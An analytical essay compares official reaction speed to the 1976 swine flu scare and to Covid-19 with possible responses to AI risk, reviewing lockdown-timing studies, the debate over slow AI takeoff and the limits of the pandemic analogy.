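Companies and governments that act on early signs will sometimes act unnecessarily. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a new strain of swine influenza. Other recruits were infected, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

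The recognition and decision lags together lasted less than two months, which is unusually fast. Implementation took another six months. Manufacturers had to produce the vaccine, and their insurers refused to cover it until Congress passed a law on liability in August. The first people received injections on 1 October.

No epidemic ever appeared outside the base. The government suspended the programme on 16 December after reports that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Later studies estimated about one additional case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies more than 400 cases.

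Preparing may still have been right, because a severe pandemic could have killed far more people than the vaccine harmed, and nobody could know in March that the strain would disappear. But Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating ordering the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Officials had to order the vaccine early because it took months to make. They could then have stored it and agreed beforehand how many cases outside Fort Dix would start the injections, instead of deciding in March to begin them in October.

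The officials worried that influenza might spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, so waiting for more cases would have been risky. But six months without an outbreak was important new evidence, and nothing in the plan required anyone to reconsider it.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. Suppose one model in 20 has a dangerous ability. A test detects it in 90% of the models that have it but also gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Only about a third of the test's alarms are real. If the developer acts only when a second, independent and equally accurate test is also positive, about four-fifths of the alarms are real. But the developer then misses 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%, and the second test takes time.

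How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on what they do in response to an alarm. If OpenAI's September pause had turned out to be unnecessary, the company would have lost 11 days of training and could then have resumed. It could reasonably pause on weak evidence several times a year. Vaccinating millions of healthy people requires stronger evidence because vaccination can't be reversed.

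## What delay cost in the Covid-19 pandemic, and whether AI is comparable

In 1976 the American government prepared for an epidemic that never came. In early 2020, by contrast, many governments acted late against Covid-19, and people who worry about AI often cite that delay as a warning. Whether they are right depends on how much harm the delay did and how closely the growth of AI resembles the spread of a virus.

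### Britain's slow start

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the trouble began with poor information. Britain could not test enough people or track the virus well, so ministers did not know how far it had spread. The health department gave them misleading assurances, and many people believed the country was well prepared.

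By 13 March 2020 it was clear that cases were several times higher than earlier estimates. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if someone in their household was ill, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The Inquiry concludes that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. It also thinks that if the advice had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

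Inexperience can't explain the delays that followed in the autumn. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it waited 18 days to impose a two-week lockdown. All four governments failed to prepare for a more transmissible variant, although the Inquiry considers Alpha's arrival entirely foreseeable. They did better when Delta appeared in 2021, postponing the end of restrictions so more people could get vaccinated first.

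### Counting deaths that did not happen

The Inquiry's best-known figure is that an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, who worked in three steps:

1. They simulated an epidemic in each of England's seven health regions, with infection spreading between age groups and in care homes.
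2. They looked for transmission rates that made the simulation match the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys.
3. They ran the simulation again with the lockdown a week earlier or a week later, and compared the numbers of deaths.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as it happened | 48,600 | |
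| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The 23,000 is the difference between the first two rows. Given the range in the first row, the true figure could be between about 10,000 and 33,000.

The timing of the lockdown's start affected deaths much more than the timing of its end. In the same model, extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented only about 8,300 deaths by December. Infections had fallen to a low level by the time it ended, whereas in March they were doubling every few days.

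Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a much simpler method. They estimated that confirmed cases in England grew by a factor of 1.21 a day at first, which means doubling every 3.6 days. The factor fell to about 1.06 after the voluntary measures and 0.96 after the lockdown. If all the measures come d days earlier and work equally well, the epidemic turns at a lower level, and

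total cases ≈ actual total / 1.21^d

Acting seven days earlier divides the number of cases by 3.8, a 74% reduction, and acting 14 days earlier divides it by 14.4, a 93% reduction. Simulations by Arnold and colleagues gave the same percentages. They also suggested that if England had acted a week earlier, it could have reached the case numbers of 1 June after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69.

The effect was similar in Germany. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model in which a five-day shift changed the total number of cases at least threefold.

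Arnold and colleagues estimated a 74% reduction in cases, while Knock and colleagues estimated a 47% reduction in deaths. Care homes probably explain part of the difference. More than a quarter of the deaths happened in care homes, and infections there kept rising during the lockdown, so earlier restrictions on everyone else would have helped their residents less.

All these calculations assume that people would have behaved the same way a week earlier, when fewer people were dying and the danger seemed more remote. They also cover only the period up to the summer. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures had come earlier too. But postponing an infection was still useful, because the share of infected people who died fell from about 1% to 0.8% during the first wave as treatment improved, and vaccination began in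 December.

### What exactly would have moved

In November 2025, researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation later agreed that one summary had sounded too certain, objecting in its letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* to the claim that modelling had "established" the 23,000 figure. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the word was too definitive. He stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week too late, which also rests on other evidence.

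More importantly, the regulator also found that the Inquiry's summary had attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that the simulation had brought both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week.

Arnold and colleagues' growth factors give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the two changes in growth are two weeks apart, as they were in the case data:

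| What happens a week earlier | Reduction in cases by 1 June |
|---|---|
| Only the lockdown | about 40% |
| Only the voluntary measures | nearly 60% |
| Both | 74% |

The figure of 23,000 is therefore better read as the number of deaths due to a week's delay in the whole response. An earlier lockdown alone would probably have prevented fewer.

### The United States

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, asked the same question about American counties. They modeled the country as many local epidemics linked by travel. They used reported infections, deaths and travel data to estimate how transmission changed in each county from March to early May 2020. Then they simulated the epidemic again with the same changes one or two weeks earlier.

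According to Arnold and colleagues, acting one week earlier would have prevented 57% of reported infections and 54% of deaths by 3 May. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89% of both. Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented* estimates that the two weeks would have prevented more than a million cases and 59,000 deaths. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020) reports slightly higher one-week percentages from the first version of the study, with 95% ranges of 55 to 68% for infections and 46 to 62% for deaths.

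According to the Johns Hopkins review of *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, the study combines all control measures and applies mainly to densely populated cities. It can therefore estimate what an earlier response would have achieved, but it cannot show which parts were necessary.

### The case against the lockdown figures

The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), considers the claim of 23,000 deaths not credible. He makes four main points:

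- A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average.
- A study in the journal *Health Economics* did not find fewer excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) in countries that acted earlier.
- The statistician Simon Wood estimated that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns.
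- Sweden never locked down, yet it had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe.

The 3% figure and the example of Sweden are evidence about the effect of lockdowns, not the effect of delay. If people stay at home because they are frightened or because the government advises it, a legal order may add little, but the number of deaths still depends on when they start. Arnold and colleagues estimate that more than half of the fall in the epidemic's growth rate in England came before the lockdown took effect. Paton is therefore right that voluntary changes did a great deal to slow the epidemic, but delaying those changes by a week would also have led to many more deaths.

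Wood's estimate is hard to check because nobody recorded when people caught the virus. Confirmed cases in England stopped growing between 3 and 7 April. Subtracting the roughly ten days from infection to hospital puts the peak of infections between 24 and 28 March, in the first days of the lockdown. If that delay was a few days longer, infections peaked before the lockdown.

Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below 1. But in their model, the trend in transmission can change only on dates when government policy changed, so the model is a poor test of whether people acted earlier on their own.

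The *Health Economics* study is Paton's strongest point because it is about timing. But countries differ in many ways, and those with the worst outbreaks have the most reason to act early, which can hide the benefit. A comparison within England avoids some of these problems. London's epidemic began about two weeks before most of the country's, so the same lockdown came later in its course. London had 96 deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave, compared with 86 nationally, even though its population is younger. London is also more crowded, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

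An earlier lockdown does not always help. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Ireland, found that bringing lockdowns forward by one or two weeks would have reduced hospital admissions in most cases. For the second lockdown, the result for a one-week shift was inconclusive because people were already reducing their contacts.

Paton also cites studies which conclude that lockdowns did far more harm than good. Even if that is true, it isn't an argument for waiting, because a government that is going to lock down can do it for a shorter time if it starts early, and one that trusts people to act on advice can give the advice early.

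### Krakovna's argument about slow takeoff

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the pandemic to question the common expectation that a slow AI takeoff would be safer than a sudden one. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years and the intermediate steps are visible. The researcher Paul Christiano defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

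Krakovna listed three advantages that people expect from the extra time, and argued that governments had them before Covid-19 and mostly wasted them:

- **Experience.** Countries had dealt with SARS, a related disease, but did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that people can spread before they have symptoms.
- **Warning signs.** Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China. Most did neither.
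- **Consensus.** As late as March, people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to risk looking as if they were overreacting.

She concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. She called the argument fairly speculative.

The Inquiry's account, published five years later, supports much of her description, at least for Britain. It also supports her later observation that governments seemed to react faster to new variants with practice. She took this as a sign that institutions could learn from smaller AI disasters how to handle larger ones. But Britain needed three waves to learn, and the first wave alone killed tens of thousands of people.

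Matthew Barnett replied that the pandemic looks more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, but in a slow takeoff AI systems would improve gradually all over the world. He also expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, whereas it took months of careful analysis to show that Covid-19 was worse than seasonal flu.

Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response in 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff over months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 was a better guide to a slow one. Experts had warned of a pandemic for years, and there had been several recent epidemics. She accepted that AI's more gradual improvement was a reason for optimism, but she doubted that seeing AI's effects would lead people to expect much stronger AI. If every home had a robot, she wrote, some people would conclude that AI was harmless because their own robot had never tried to take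 over the world.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected instead that institutions would have years to respond in a slow AI takeoff. Most acted on Covid-19 within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for that pandemic. He conceded that AI might never cause the kind of obvious crisis that makes governments decide quickly.

Shah also argued that AI developers can prevent the problem by not deploying a dangerous system, while governments can only limit the damage from a new virus. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed but thought nobody could hope to prevent them all.

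Finally, Shah expected fewer surprises from AI than from the pandemic. He thought the reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals would stay much the same as the systems became more powerful, so people could learn from weaker ones. The pandemic had brought new difficulties, such as worldwide shortages. Krakovna replied that governments could have foreseen the shortage of protective equipment. When another participant listed failures at well-understood tasks, such as expanding testing, Shah accepted that these failures weakened his argument.

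Events since 2020 support Shah on one point. A few companies build the most capable models, and OpenAI stopped training within hours of an incident in September 2026. No government could have stopped the virus that way. His concession has also proved important, because AI laws have taken years when there was no emergency.

### "Think back to February 2020"

The comparison reached a much larger audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by the head of an AI start-up (Shumer, 2026). Shumer recalls the weeks shortly before Covid-19 changed everyone's life, when anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed eccentric. He believes AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase.

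His main evidence is his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to a finished product. He expects similar changes in law, finance, medicine and other office work within one to five years. He thinks many people miss this because they judge AI by an old or free version.

Shumer is a single witness with a business interest in AI, and he works in software, where AI has improved especially fast. His point about outdated impressions is more convincing, and even his critic Coogan agrees with it in *AI Is Not Covid*.

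Coogan objects to the comparison itself for two reasons. First, Covid-19 cases followed a logistic curve because the virus eventually ran out of people to infect. He thinks AI has much more room to grow, but that people will experience its growth as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. This resembles the argument that AI is a normal technology. Second, anyone could catch Covid-19, while AI affects some jobs far more than others. AI's ability to write software gives a surgeon little reason to change plans if patients still want a human to operate.

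The first objection is weaker than it looks, because an S-curve makes delay safe only if it levels off before serious harm occurs. In March 2020 people knew that infections had a ceiling, but it was too high to prevent such harm. By December, about 8% to 22% of people had caught the virus, depending on the English region, and Knock and colleagues found that immunity had played a minimal role in ending the first wave.

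Coogan's second objection is sound for jobs. The share of American firms using AI hardly changed from December 2025 to May 2026, a much slower pace than in the three weeks Shumer recalls. This doesn't refute Shumer's forecast for jobs, which covers several years. But uneven exposure is less reassuring about other dangers, because AI could threaten a hospital's computers even if the surgeon's job is safe.

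Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply whose title also begins *Something big is happening in AI*, object that opening with a deadly pandemic is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a useful technology. They add that some of the panicked behaviour of 2020 was wrong even for a pandemic. Their examples of what AI can do include finding the most urgent messages among thousands from hospital patients and helping stroke survivors to speak. An analogy can frighten people and still be accurate, but these examples show that AI differs from a virus in an important way, because it can also help people.

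### Comparing AI and Covid-19 feature by feature

The comparison between Covid-19 and AI works best for showing how much a fast-growing problem can grow during a delay and how institutions fail, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how much harm a delay in responding to AI will do or deciding how much to give up to avoid one.

| Feature | Covid-19 in Europe, March 2020 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
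| Doubling time | about 3 days | about 3 to 7 months for time horizons |
| Example of a delay | 10 days from clear evidence to the UK lockdown | 63 months from proposal to enforcement of the EU's AI Act |
| That delay in doublings | about 3 | about 9 |
| Ceiling | known: everyone catches it | unknown |
| Measurements | cases, hospital admissions and deaths | test results, with no agreed measure of danger |
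| Harm as the quantity doubles | roughly doubles | unknown, and may change suddenly |
| Effect of stopping growth | infections fall, but the dead stay dead | existing capabilities remain |
| Benefits of the thing that grows | none | large |

Governments have far more calendar time to respond to AI than they had to respond to Covid-19. Britain's ten days between clear evidence and lockdown correspond to about 13 months for a capability that doubles every four months, and the two months that Shah mentions correspond to nearly seven years. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that an epidemic as fast as early Covid-19 leaves effectively no time to learn before deciding. A four-month doubling time leaves some, but it helps only if institutions use it. The EU's nine doublings would have taken 27 days in March 2020, so by this measure its AI rules were slower than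 Britain's lockdown.

Some of the institutional failures of the pandemic could easily happen again with AI. In early 2020 Britain had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread, and ministers relied on assurances from an overconfident department. Evaluators of AI have run short of tasks hard enough to test the best models, and outsiders depend on developers for much of the evidence about unreleased models.

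The comparison is weakest in how growth relates to harm. When infections double, deaths roughly double a few weeks later, so researchers can estimate how many deaths a week's delay causes. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI. If a model's time horizon (the length of tasks it can do) doubles, the danger may hardly change because a serious attack is still beyond the model, or it may rise sharply because such an attack has just become possible.

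Late action can also achieve less against AI than against Covid-19. Infections in England fell week after week after the lockdown, whereas a pause in AI development only stops capabilities from growing further. It does not remove the open-weight models that people already have. However, unlike an infection, an AI capability is not a harm in itself.

The harm done by restraint also differs. Lockdowns deprived people of work, schooling and company, but the virus itself had no benefits to lose. Restrictions on AI take away some of the benefits of AI itself, such as better software or faster medical research, so a false alarm wastes those benefits as well as the effort of responding. Restrictions also become harder to impose as more people come to rely on AI, as Collingridge's dilemma of control predicts.
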